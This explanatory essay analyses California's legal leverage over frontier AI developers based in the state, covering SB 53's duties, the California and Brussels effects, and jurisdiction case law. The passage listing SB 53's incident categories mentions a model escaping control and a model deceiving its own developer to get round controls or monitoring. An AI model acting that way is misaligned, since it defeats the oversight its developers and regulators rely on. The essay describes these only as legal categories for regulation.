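# California's leverage over frontier AI developers headquartered in the state

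## Where the leading AI developers are based

Most of the Western companies that build the largest AI models are based in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. California's legislature, courts and law enforcement officials have powers over companies with offices and staff in the state that they would not have over companies that only sold products there. In 2025 California also enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a statute aimed specifically at these AI developers.

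California's economy is the fourth largest in the world, according to the state government, so California would have some power over OpenAI even if the company were based in Texas, because OpenAI would still want customers in the state. The additional power California gains from having OpenAI's offices, managers and researchers in San Francisco is whatever would have been different about a given rule, lawsuit or negotiation had the company been based in another state, which in some cases is very little.

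### Some terms from American law

An American company has two legal homes, often in different states: its state of incorporation and its headquarters. Founders choose the state of incorporation by filing papers to form the company under that state's law, and many choose Delaware without opening an office there. The headquarters, which US courts call the principal place of business, is where senior managers direct the company.

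Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document a company files with the federal securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, lists Delaware as its state of incorporation and San Francisco as the location of its principal executive offices. Delaware law therefore governs the company's internal arrangements, such as who elects the directors and whose interests they must consider. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will be able to elect a majority of its board. These arrangements are central to Anthropic's account of itself as a company committed to safety. California's authority is over the company's offices in the state, the people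 who work in them and what the managers do there.

Every state has an attorney general, its chief law officer, who can investigate companies and sue them in the state's name. California's voters elect theirs, so the governor does not control the office.

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Legislators need a test they can measure, so California counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many.

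That threshold is central to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, sets out the duties, which mostly concern disclosure: publishing safety frameworks and reports, reporting serious incidents to the state, and not retaliating against whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The definitions depend on computation and revenue, not on where a developer is based.

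### Nine developers and their addresses

The table below covers nine Western companies that develop large general-purpose models. The evidence is uneven. Anthropic and SpaceX both filed papers with the securities regulator in 2026, while the headquarters listed for OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere come from Forbes' *The AI 50 2024* (2024), a magazine list of AI start-ups. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have had the same head offices for years. The research column lists the main known centres of each company's model work, and is the least certain because companies seldom publish how many researchers work in each office.

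| Developer | Headquarters | Place of incorporation | Main base of AI research | Date of the evidence on headquarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | San Francisco, California | Delaware | San Francisco | April 2024 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco, California | Delaware | San Francisco | October 2026 |
| Google (Alphabet) | Mountain View, California | Delaware | Mountain View, with a large hub in London | August 2026 |
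| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Delaware | Menlo Park | Long-standing address |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Starbase, Texas (parent); Palo Alto, California (AI unit) | Texas (parent) | Palo Alto | June to October 2026 |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Washington | Redmond, with teams in the Bay Area and London | Long-standing address |
| Amazon | Seattle, Washington | Delaware | Seattle and the Bay Area | Long-standing address |
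| Mistral | Paris | France | Paris | April 2024 |
| Cohere | Toronto | Canada | Toronto | April 2024 |

None of the companies in the table is incorporated in California. Any leverage the state has over them because of their location comes from their headquarters, offices and staff there.

SpaceX fits the table awkwardly. Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company acquired xAI, his AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, effective 2 February 2026. The parent company is Texan under both legal tests. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it as a Texas corporation with its principal executive offices at Starbase, the town it created in south Texas.

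SpaceX's AI business did not follow it there. CoStar, a property-data company, described Palo Alto after the merger as the corporate home of SpaceX's AI work, close to Silicon Valley's engineers, with the supporting industrial sites in Memphis, Tennessee. An earlier Teslarati report, *Elon Musk's AI empire grows as xAI leases Palo Alto space*, placed xAI's headquarters at 1450 Page Mill Road and said the company had leased roughly 105,000 square feet more in a building that shares its car park. The company was still on Page Mill Road in late October 2026, when Liu and Lindberg (2026) covered a demonstration outside for a student newspaper in *"SpaceXAI Has Gotta Go" Protesters Gather Outside of SpaceXAI Headquarters*.

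xAI's name has changed more than its location. The company became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and Musk said in October that it would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

This evidence does not include a count of researchers by city, but it is reasonable to infer that xAI's research staff work mainly in Palo Alto. The company has its headquarters there and a second large office next door, and the location's attraction is the local supply of engineers. California therefore has xAI's staff and offices, but its parent's legal home is in Texas. This affects which claims each state's courts can hear. A state's courts can normally hear any claim against a company that is headquartered or incorporated there. Otherwise, the claim must arise from something the company did in the state or directed at it.

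SpaceX also shows that a company can have an office in a state without being based there. California's register of companies, kept by the Secretary of State, lists it as a Texas corporation with its principal office in Texas and a California office in Hawthorne, near Los Angeles. Even the location of a headquarters can be partly unclear. The register gives a Texas address for SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, while the June share filing lists him at Hawthorne. Anyone disputing where SpaceX's managers direct the company from would argue over details like these.

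### The claim that California has 32 of the top 50 AI companies

California's politicians usually describe the concentration by citing how many of the top 50 AI companies are based in the state. The familiar figure is 32, but an earlier one was slightly higher. *California looks to preserve its role as 'global hub' for generative AI* (Route Fifty, 2023), which covered an executive order Newsom issued that September, gave 35 of the world's top 50. A year later, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, he said that 32 of the 50 largest were in California (Fortune, 2024). In March 2025 the California Governor's Office put that figure in the headline of a release, *ICYMI* (2025), which does not name the list it comes from and refers to the "nation's" top companies in one sentence and to top companies "worldwide" in another.

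The groups that sponsored SB 1047, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, attributed the figure of 32 to Forbes in their statement on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Forbes's April 2024 list supports this attribution, giving California headquarters for exactly 32 of its 50 companies: 21 in San Francisco, nine in the rest of the Bay Area, and two elsewhere. Those two are Anduril, a weapons maker in Costa Mesa, and Unstructured, a software company in Sacramento.

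The list is a flawed measure of the frontier because only privately held companies were eligible, which ruled out Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Forbes was also looking for promising businesses. It scored about 1,900 submissions with an algorithm and passed them to judges, working with two venture capital firms, one of which, Sequoia, had investments in 11 of the 50 winners. Most of the winners apply AI or sell tools for it, including Notion, which makes office software, Harvey, which serves law firms, and Photoroom, a photo editor. Forbes described only five of the 50 as developing or researching AI models in general: Adept, Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. Three of those five are Californian. The list does not include xAI, which was already a year old.

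Later editions are no better for this purpose. Forbes (2026) explained in its note on method that the newest list had shifted from the big model laboratories towards start-ups with sustainable businesses. The inputs to its algorithm include funding history, customer traction and employee satisfaction scores, and the published "top 50" is unranked.

The statistic has since been misdescribed. In an interview clip transcribed in PolitiQuote's *32 of the 50 top market cap AI companies*, Newsom called the 50 the top companies by market capitalisation. Forbes cannot have chosen them that way, because its companies are private and market capitalisation is the stock-market value of a listed company. Wharton's *SB 53*, a business school commentary, combines the 32 with a figure on job advertisements, appears to credit both to Stanford's AI Index, and concludes that California has "unique leverage".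 The pairing probably comes from the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), which credits only the job figure to Stanford. The office's later *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) is more precise, claiming 33 of the top 50 "privately held" AI companies.

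### A count of the frontier alone

Far fewer than 50 companies are frontier developers. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and Microsoft. Four of those five have their headquarters in California. However, Brookings also wrote that no existing model had reached 10^26 operations. Both statements cannot be right, because the law doesn't cover a company that hasn't trained or started training such a model, whatever its revenue. The five names are better read as an informed view of who is at the frontier than as a legal finding.

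SpaceX also belongs in this group. It describes its models as frontier models, and since the merger xAI almost certainly exceeds the act's revenue threshold, because the act counts affiliates' revenue. That makes six companies. Four have their headquarters in California, or five if xAI is counted by where it works. Only Microsoft is outside California by both measures. The counts are still four and five among all nine companies in the table, since Microsoft and Amazon are in Washington State and Mistral and Cohere are abroad.

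Between two thirds and five sixths of frontier AI developers are based in California, though there are so few of them that one relocation would change the share considerably. The popular figure of 32 in 50, or 64 per cent, is about right for the group of companies it covers, but that group is not the frontier developers.

AI employment as a whole is far less concentrated. California had 15.7 per cent of US job advertisements for AI work in 2024, ahead of Texas with 8.8 and New York with 5.8, according to Stanford figures cited in a release from the California Governor's Office. Companies all over the country hire people to apply AI, but very few train the largest models, and California's unusual position comes from those few.

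### Google's move from London to Mountain View

The concentration in California increased during 2026. Until 2023 Google ran two AI laboratories, Google Brain at its headquarters in Mountain View and DeepMind in London. It merged them that year as Google DeepMind, but the researchers stayed on separate continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places. Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Google was gathering its AI leadership in Mountain View (carried by The Straits Times as *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026).

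Most of the people directing Gemini, Google's main family of models, are now in California. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-time DeepMind researcher who now runs Google's AI research and operations, moved from Britain to Mountain View in 2026. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important project on AI for programming, also moved from Britain to California. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, gave up day-to-day management to become the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

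Bloomberg named two people who had moved but gave no figures for the research staff as a whole, so its report doesn't show how common such moves are. Hassabis remains in London, where Google has opened a new office and says it still has an important hub. Some departures have not brought staff to California. For example, Simon Bouton, who oversees DeepMind's operational staff, was planning to join a London start-up. Others have left Google for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both in San Francisco and which Bloomberg treats as the rivals Google is chasing.

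The executive who decides how Google builds its models has moved from London to California, which puts him within reach of the state's employment law and investigators in a way he was not before. Google was already a Californian company, so its legal homes have not changed. It made the move for competitive reasons, because it was months late with its most powerful model and was losing researchers. The move came in SB 53's first year in force, which suggests that the law mattered little to Google compared with the advantages of having the people who run Gemini in one building.

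## Leverage from market access and leverage from location

California changed the behaviour of companies based elsewhere long before it had AI laboratories to regulate. Carmakers are the standard example. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, described their case in *Trading Up* (1995) and coined the term "California effect" for the spread of a large market's stricter standards to producers and governments outside it. He argued that economic integration can, under certain circumstances, strengthen consumer and environmental standards, in reply to critics of globalisation who had said that free trade pushes standards down (summarised in Vogel and Kagan, *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*).

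The California effect depends on market-access leverage, which is the power a state gets from having a company's customers. Location leverage is the power it gets from having the company's offices, managers or staff. California has both over most frontier AI developers, so the two are easy to confuse. The effect of the market is easier to see with cars, because California had some assembly plants but almost none of the carmakers' head offices.

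### How California's car standards spread

The process starts with the size of California's market, which large carmakers would be reluctant to give up. Californians accounted for roughly an eighth of American consumer spending in 2020, according to WVTF's *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (2022), a radio piece that features Vogel.

In 1970 Congress let California set tighter limits on exhaust emissions than the rest of the country, and the state did so. Each carmaker could then stop selling in California and lose those sales, build a cleaner car for California and a dirtier one for everywhere else, or build every car to the Californian standard. The choice between one version and two depended on whether a second version cost more to design and build than the cleaner equipment did. Carmakers sold some models in separate Californian versions for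 years. But when a company built every car to the Californian standard, drivers in other states got cleaner cars without any change in their own law, which scholars call a de facto effect.

A de jure effect occurs when other governments change their laws to match California's. Josephson (2024), in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Vogel's account of how this happened with cars. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level, again allowed California to go further, and let other states choose between the two. In 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's standards. By the time of the Congressional Research Service's *California's Waiver Request Under the Clean Air Act to Control Greenhouse Gases*, fourteen states and the District of Columbia had adopted Californian standards.

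States that departed from the federal emissions rule had to copy California's exactly, which spared carmakers a patchwork of state standards. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) reprints 1965 testimony in which James Quigley, a federal health official, imagined designing engines for a different rule in every state: "You would go out of your mind".

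The California effect also reached Europe. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, describe how Germany pressed for stricter European emission standards in the 1980s. One reason was public alarm over acid rain. Another was that German carmakers exported heavily to the United States and already built cars that could meet tougher limits. Stricter European rules would let them sell similar cars at home and abroad, and would cost some of their European rivals more.

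None of this depended on where the carmakers were based. Most had their head offices in Michigan, Japan or Germany, but the rule applied to the cars they sold in California. General Motors would have faced the same limit if it had been based in Los Angeles. California did later take an interest in attracting producers, although its emission rules worked without them. ICCT (2017), from a research group on clean transport, attributes the state's push for electric vehicles partly to a wish to compete in the global car market.

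It is less clear how far the effect extends beyond cars. Perkins and Neumayer found that, in a large sample of developing countries, those exporting cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. So did those with more foreign investment in their car industries. Earlier statistical studies had mixed results, which Perkins and Neumayer attribute partly to data that lumped all industries and trading partners together.

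*Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined overall spending on pollution abatement in each US state from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". One likely reason is that much of this spending goes on factories and power stations. Rules about a product apply wherever it is made, but rules about production mostly apply only where the production happens. A factory in Ohio can therefore sell to Californians without California regulating its emissions.

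### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, developed a fuller theory from the European case. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, asked how the European Union can set standards for companies worldwide without other countries' agreement. In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions that a jurisdiction has to meet:

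- It has a large consumer market, so companies lose a lot by leaving.
- It has regulatory capacity, meaning the institutions and expertise to write workable rules and enforce them.
- It has the political will to adopt strict rules.
- Its rules apply to inelastic targets, meaning things that companies cannot easily move out of the regulator's reach.
- Production is non-divisible, meaning that companies do better to follow one standard everywhere than to vary their products or conduct from place to place.

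Bradford criticises the theory behind the California effect for recognising market size and economies of scale but neglecting regulatory capacity and inelasticity. She also identifies reasons other than scale for companies to follow one standard. Two companies cannot legally merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the strictest regulator decides for everyone. Some companies cannot cleanly separate one region's data from the rest, and others want one reputation worldwide.

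The five conditions do not include where the producer is based. If every AI company in California moved to New York, California would still meet them almost as well as it does now.

Inelasticity best distinguishes the two kinds of leverage, and consumers are the clearest example of an inelastic target. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the EU's then-proposed AI law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) point out that people do not leave the EU because restaurant meals become more expensive. Because the customers stay, a company that wants their money has to accept the local rules.

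Capital is an elastic target for regulation because, unlike consumers, it can go elsewhere when rules become burdensome. Bradford notes that the United States concentrated in recent decades on regulating finance, while the EU concentrated on consumer markets and the environment. She thinks this partly explains why European rules spread further. Josephson gives two more examples of elastic targets: companies ship hazardous waste to countries with laxer disposal rules, and shipowners register merchant ships in places such as Panama and Liberia.

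California can regulate an AI company in San Francisco through its customers in the state or through its operations there. The customers will stay in California, but the company could in principle move its offices, managers and researchers to Austin or Seattle. The wording of a rule determines which kind of leverage it uses. A duty on anyone who offers a chatbot to people in California depends on where the customers are, while a duty on anyone who employs AI researchers in California depends on where the researchers work.

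Siegmann and Anderljung use "inelasticity" more broadly, to mean how little a market shrinks when rules raise costs or reduce quality. Their definition also covers business customers, who can move more easily than consumers. A hedge fund, for example, could move its assets out of the EU if European rules made a financial product too expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung expect few companies to move whole operations to avoid AI rules, because moving is costly. Moving from California to Nevada is easier than leaving the EU, so business customers are probably somewhat more likely to leave California over such rules.

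### When a company complies, and when it stays

Two conditions express the difference between the two kinds of leverage. Both compare totals over the same period, here five years, because a company pays for a move once but benefits from its location every year.

For market access, let P be the profit the company would lose if it stopped selling to Californians, before counting the cost of California's rules. Let S be the cost of the rules that apply because it sells there. The company complies and keeps selling if:

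P > S

For location, let L be the costs that moving would remove, including taxes as well as rules. Let B be the benefits of being in the Bay Area, such as the supply of researchers and investors, compared with the best alternative. Let M be the one-off cost of moving. The company stays if:

L < B + M

The table shows the company's gain from each combination of choices, measured against a company that has never had offices or customers in California.

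| | Sells to Californians | Does not sell to Californians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays in the Bay Area | P − S + B − L | B − L |
| Moves to another state | P − S − M | −M |

Moving from the top row to the bottom costs the company B + M and saves it L in either column. The difference between the columns is P − S in both rows. The company can therefore decide where to work separately from where to sell.

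Suppose the legislature then places a new duty on anyone who sells AI models to Californians. S rises, while L, B and M barely change. A company that preferred San Francisco before the law still prefers it afterwards. A threat to move to Texas over the new duty is not credible, because the duty would still apply to the company there. Moving might save a little, perhaps by making it harder for investigators to question its staff, but it would remove almost none of the cost of complying. A threat to stop selling in California is more serious, and is credible if S is greater than P.

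A company could still leave after such a law passed. Taxes and housing costs might already have brought L close to B + M, in which case the new duty would be a poor explanation for the departure. Or the founder might be angry enough to pay for the move even though the company would be worse off for leaving.

If a rule applies to any company with either customers or offices in California, a company can escape it only by giving up both. Escaping is worthwhile only if the rule costs more than the company gains from the market and the location together.

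A rough, hypothetical example shows how the first condition works. A company has revenue of $500 million a year, SB 53's threshold for a large developer. Half of that revenue comes from the United States, and Californians provide an eighth of that half, in line with their share of national consumer spending. The company's Californian revenue is then about $31 million a year.

Siegmann and Anderljung cite venture capitalists' estimates that the average AI company has a profit margin of 50 to 60 per cent. At 50 per cent, the company makes about $16 million a year from Californians, or $78 million over five years, so it should accept any set of sales rules that costs less than that. A compliance team of ten people, at $400,000 each per year, would cost $20 million over five years.

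For a real developer the limit is probably higher. P is the profit a company would lose by withdrawing, which can be large even if the company loses money overall. Training a model costs the same whether or not Californians can use it, so a company that withdraws loses their payments and saves only the cost of serving them. California's technology companies probably also buy more than their share of AI services. P also grows with revenue, while the cost of writing a safety report hardly does. With revenue of $5 billion, the limit in this example would be about $780 million.

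The calculation assumes that a company must choose between the whole Californian market and none of it. A developer could instead withhold a single product, and P would then be only the profit from that product. The location of the developer's headquarters does not affect the calculation, so a company in Austin or Paris with the same sales would face the same choice.

### What each kind of leverage reaches

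| | Market-access leverage | Location leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the power | Customers in the state | Offices, managers and staff in the state |
| What it reaches most easily | Products on sale, including their features, labels and documentation | Workplaces, records and people, including those working on unreleased models |
| How it fails | The company withdraws from the market | The company relocates, or moves the people concerned |
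| Who can use it | Any government with a large enough market, and several at the same time | The governments of the places where the company works |

Market-access leverage is strongest when the state's concern is the product the company sells. Bradford's book, which Josephson quotes, uses human rights to show the limit of this leverage. The EU can make a trade agreement conditional on signing a human rights treaty, but it has trouble enforcing the treaty in North Africa or the Middle East. Keeping a non-compliant product out of Europe is much easier than policing how other governments treat people outside the European market.

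Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a law firm's guide to the state's new laws, explains that large frontier developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. A model used only inside the company has no customers, but a legislature could still make the right to sell another model conditional on honest reports about it. The state would then need a way to check whether the reports were honest. Location leverage is most useful for this, because the people who know, along with most of the records, are in the company's offices.

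Companies can also escape leverage from market access faster than leverage from location. An online service can block users in one state within days and readmit them just as quickly, so withdrawal is easy to carry out and reverse. Moving a headquarters takes much longer, and few companies would do it twice. A threat to relocate is therefore harder to believe, but if the state wrongly dismisses one, it may lose the company for good. Companies can also take partial steps, such as delaying one product or opening their next research team in another state.

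Many governments can use market-access leverage over the same company at once, which is how New York and the European Union can regulate developers based in San Francisco. California's only advantage in this kind of leverage is the size of its market. Far fewer governments have location leverage over a given company, and they don't need to be large. Washington State has about a fifth of California's population, but it has location leverage over Microsoft because the company's head office is there.

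### Predictions about AI rules

Siegmann and Anderljung's study is one of the most detailed attempts to apply this theory to AI. They divide a company's response into two decisions: whether to stay in the regulated market and, if so, whether to offer the compliant product everywhere or only where the law requires it. The company will offer one version everywhere if that is more profitable than running two. Compliance may make the product less attractive to customers elsewhere or more expensive to run there, but maintaining a second version duplicates costs.

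Those duplicated costs are higher when the two versions have to diverge early in development, which they call "early forking". A rule that affects how a company trains a model forces an early fork, so the company would have to pay for much of the training twice to offer a second version. If a rule only requires a label in a chat window, the fork can come very late, because the company could show the label only to people in California. They concluded that the EU's proposed law would probably spread in part, helped by Europe's share of the global AI market, which was at least 15 per cent. They also suggested in passing that Californian AI rules might influence federal ones.

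Their study deals mainly with sales, but they also expected that if the EU regulated AI research itself, whether or not a product reached the market, research and talent would move out, weakening Europe's innovation clusters. Such a rule would raise L. The same prediction is less certain for California, because the Bay Area has the largest cluster of frontier developers and its companies have more to lose by leaving.

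Josephson applied Bradford's five conditions to California in 2022. He put the chance of a California effect at about 80 per cent for rules on training data that includes Californians' personal information, because developers cannot reliably remove that information from a dataset collected from the whole internet, wherever they train the model. He gave the same estimate for rules modelled on the EU's proposal. For rules triggered by the amount of computation used in training, his estimate was only 20 per cent, because he saw no public demand for them and thought developers could avoid them by training smaller models or releasing less-trained versions.

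California later adopted a rule of this third type in SB 53, so his first objection has lost most of its force. His second is weaker for companies competing to have the most capable model, since staying under the threshold would mean falling behind. SB 53 also relies heavily on publication, which makes dividing the product almost pointless, because a safety report posted on a developer's website for Californians is available to everyone.

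### Whether California's power comes from its market or its residents

Commentators on Californian AI law disagree, often implicitly, about where its influence comes from. Several attribute it to the state's market. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI rules around the world, makes this case most specifically. It concludes that California's AI laws apply according to where users are, regardless of where a company has its headquarters. Its examples are SB 1001, which covers communications with "persons in California", and SB 942, which covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have over a million monthly users.

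Opponents of regulation also argue that California's laws have national reach, but they tend to present this as a complaint. Reason Foundation's *Examining California's new tech-related laws* says that compliance with California law often becomes a national default because of the state's market size. R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* warns that California bills would in practice bind every American technology company unless Congress overrode them. Reason, a libertarian magazine, has called this the "Sacramento Effect".

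Other sources emphasise the companies based in California. *California's Approach to AI Governance*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites the state's deep ties with leading AI companies and research institutions, and its share of global venture funding for AI start-ups, which was more than half in 2023. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, says the state's position at the "epicenter" of AI innovation gives it a unique opportunity to support the technology while addressing its risks. Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *AI and California's Future* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence, citing the size of the state's economy and the $122 billion in AI funding that the Bay Area raised in 2025.

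The market argument is better developed because it explains why a company would obey. Venture funding and company counts show that California has many AI companies, but not what the state can make them do. The Wharton commentary, for example, attributes the state's leverage to its resident companies, but then compares SB 53 to the car standards, which worked on manufacturers based elsewhere. It also warns that companies might relocate if they find the requirements too burdensome, although relocating would free them only from duties that depend on being in California.

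Josephson explains how the developers' location could give California influence, though over other governments rather than the companies. He thinks Californian AI rules would matter even if no company applied them outside the state, because a government that regulates its own leading industry sends a strong signal. He compares this to Iowa regulating new corn technology or West Virginia limiting coal production, but admits that the comparison is imperfect because corn and coal matter more to those states than AI does to California. The signal would also be hard to separate from party politics, because legislators in Republican states may discount anything a heavily Democratic state does.

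## Which duties in SB 53 depend on where a company is

The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) do not refer to any place. A frontier developer can be any "person" whose training run is large enough, even one with no head office, employees or customers in California. The duty to publish a report on a new model starts when the developer makes the model available to a third party, who could be anywhere.

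The text of SB 53 binds developers in Texas, London, Hangzhou and San Francisco equally. Any difference must come from other rules, which determine what cases a California court can hear, how far a state's law applies beyond its borders, and how a state collects a penalty. Under those rules, a company's location matters little for the duties to publish but a good deal for the duty to report on models it uses only internally.

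### Who the act covers

Other Californian AI laws name a place. The bill's official summary describes an existing law under which developers must document their training data if they make a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians". SB 53 has no such phrase. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), describes SB 53's reports as due each time a developer releases a new frontier model "in California". The act does not include those last two words, although a court might read such a limit into it.

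SB 53 has no location test, so coverage depends on whether a developer's training computation exceeds 10^26 operations. Brookings put that threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which was already wrong when it was published. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the first model above the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the act. Epoch AI also estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts also put recent OpenAI models above the threshold, and they expected other large laboratories to cross it soon.

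Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. All of these are outside estimates, and a newer model is not always bigger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both released in 2025, as smaller than Grok 4. A leading company's latest model therefore doesn't necessarily count. But the act adds the computing power used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers) to the original total, and it covers a developer as soon as training starts on a model meant to pass the threshold.

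On these estimates, xAI, whose parent is now a Texas company, was the first to cross SB 53's threshold. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, was still below it in October 2025, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins. SB 53 did not apply to DeepSeek's models at that date because they were too small, not because of the company's location.

### The duties one by one

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, Californian or not, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

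A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The act does not prescribe what precautions to take, but it legally requires the company to follow the framework it publishes. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

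Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, this is a short document listing details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier draft would have made the assessments themselves public, but amendments in September 2025 replaced that with confidential summaries, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 53. The committee thought this duty particularly important because the most serious risks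 may appear well before a model's release, when no transparency report exists yet.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
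- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Brookings describes this warning as going to the Office of Emergency Services, as do Singer and Phillips-Robins, but the act lets the developer warn any suitable law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. A developer in London could presumably comply by calling the British police.

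Finally, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version set the ceiling at $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still provide a transparency report, report incidents and make honest statements, but the act doesn't fine it for failing to do so. DeepSeek could therefore train a model far above the compute threshold and face no penalty under these provisions if its revenue, combined with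 its affiliates', stayed low enough.

| Duty | Who owes it | Would it bind a developer in Texas, London or Hangzhou? | What enforcement would rest on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework | Large developers | Yes, if it offers frontier models to Californians | Its website and its Californian users |
| Follow the framework | Large developers | Probably, for models offered to Californians | Records and staff, mostly at its own offices |
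| Publish a transparency report | All; more detail from large developers | Yes, if the model is available in California | Its website and its Californian users |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Doubtful if it uses the model only outside California | Records and staff, with little connection to sales |
| Report incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | All | Probably, if the model is available in California or the harm occurs there; otherwise doubtful | News of the incident, then internal records |
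| Make no false statements | All, with an extra rule for large developers | Probably, if Californians use its models | The public statement, compared with internal records |

Each row has the same answer for all three places because the act treats them alike. A company's location starts to matter when the attorney general tries to sue.

### When a Californian court can hear the case

California lets its courts hear any case that the US Constitution allows, so the limits come from the US Supreme Court. The modern rule on general jurisdiction, the power to hear any claim against a company, comes from *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014). Argentine residents sued the German carmaker in California over abuses they said its Argentine subsidiary had helped commit during Argentina's military dictatorship. Daimler's American subsidiary sold many cars in California, but the Supreme Court held that this did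 not make Daimler "at home" there, as a headquarters or incorporation in the state would have.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are at home in California by this test, so the attorney general can sue any of them there under SB 53 without showing that the breach was connected to Californian customers. To sue a company based elsewhere, the state needs specific jurisdiction, which requires a link between the claim and the company's dealings with California.

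*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) made that connection easier to show. People hurt in car crashes in Montana and Minnesota sued Ford there. Ford had designed, built and first sold those cars elsewhere, and it argued that nothing it did in the two states had caused the crashes. The Supreme Court allowed the suits to continue because Ford had advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states for years. The claims had to relate to Ford's business in the state, but that business need not have caused the injury.

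In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied similar reasoning to the internet. A Californian bought sportswear on his phone from a shop that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process payments. He alleged that Shopify had put tracking software on his phone and built a profile of him without permission. Shopify replied that it treated Californians no differently from anyone else. The court held that a company can aim its conduct at California even if it does the same thing everywhere. California's attorney general would probably sue in state court, which doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but could make the same argument there.

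These cases apply well to SB 53's duties to publish. If a developer in Texas or Hangzhou offered a frontier model to Californians through an app without publishing a transparency report, a claim over the missing report would relate directly to the developer's business in California.

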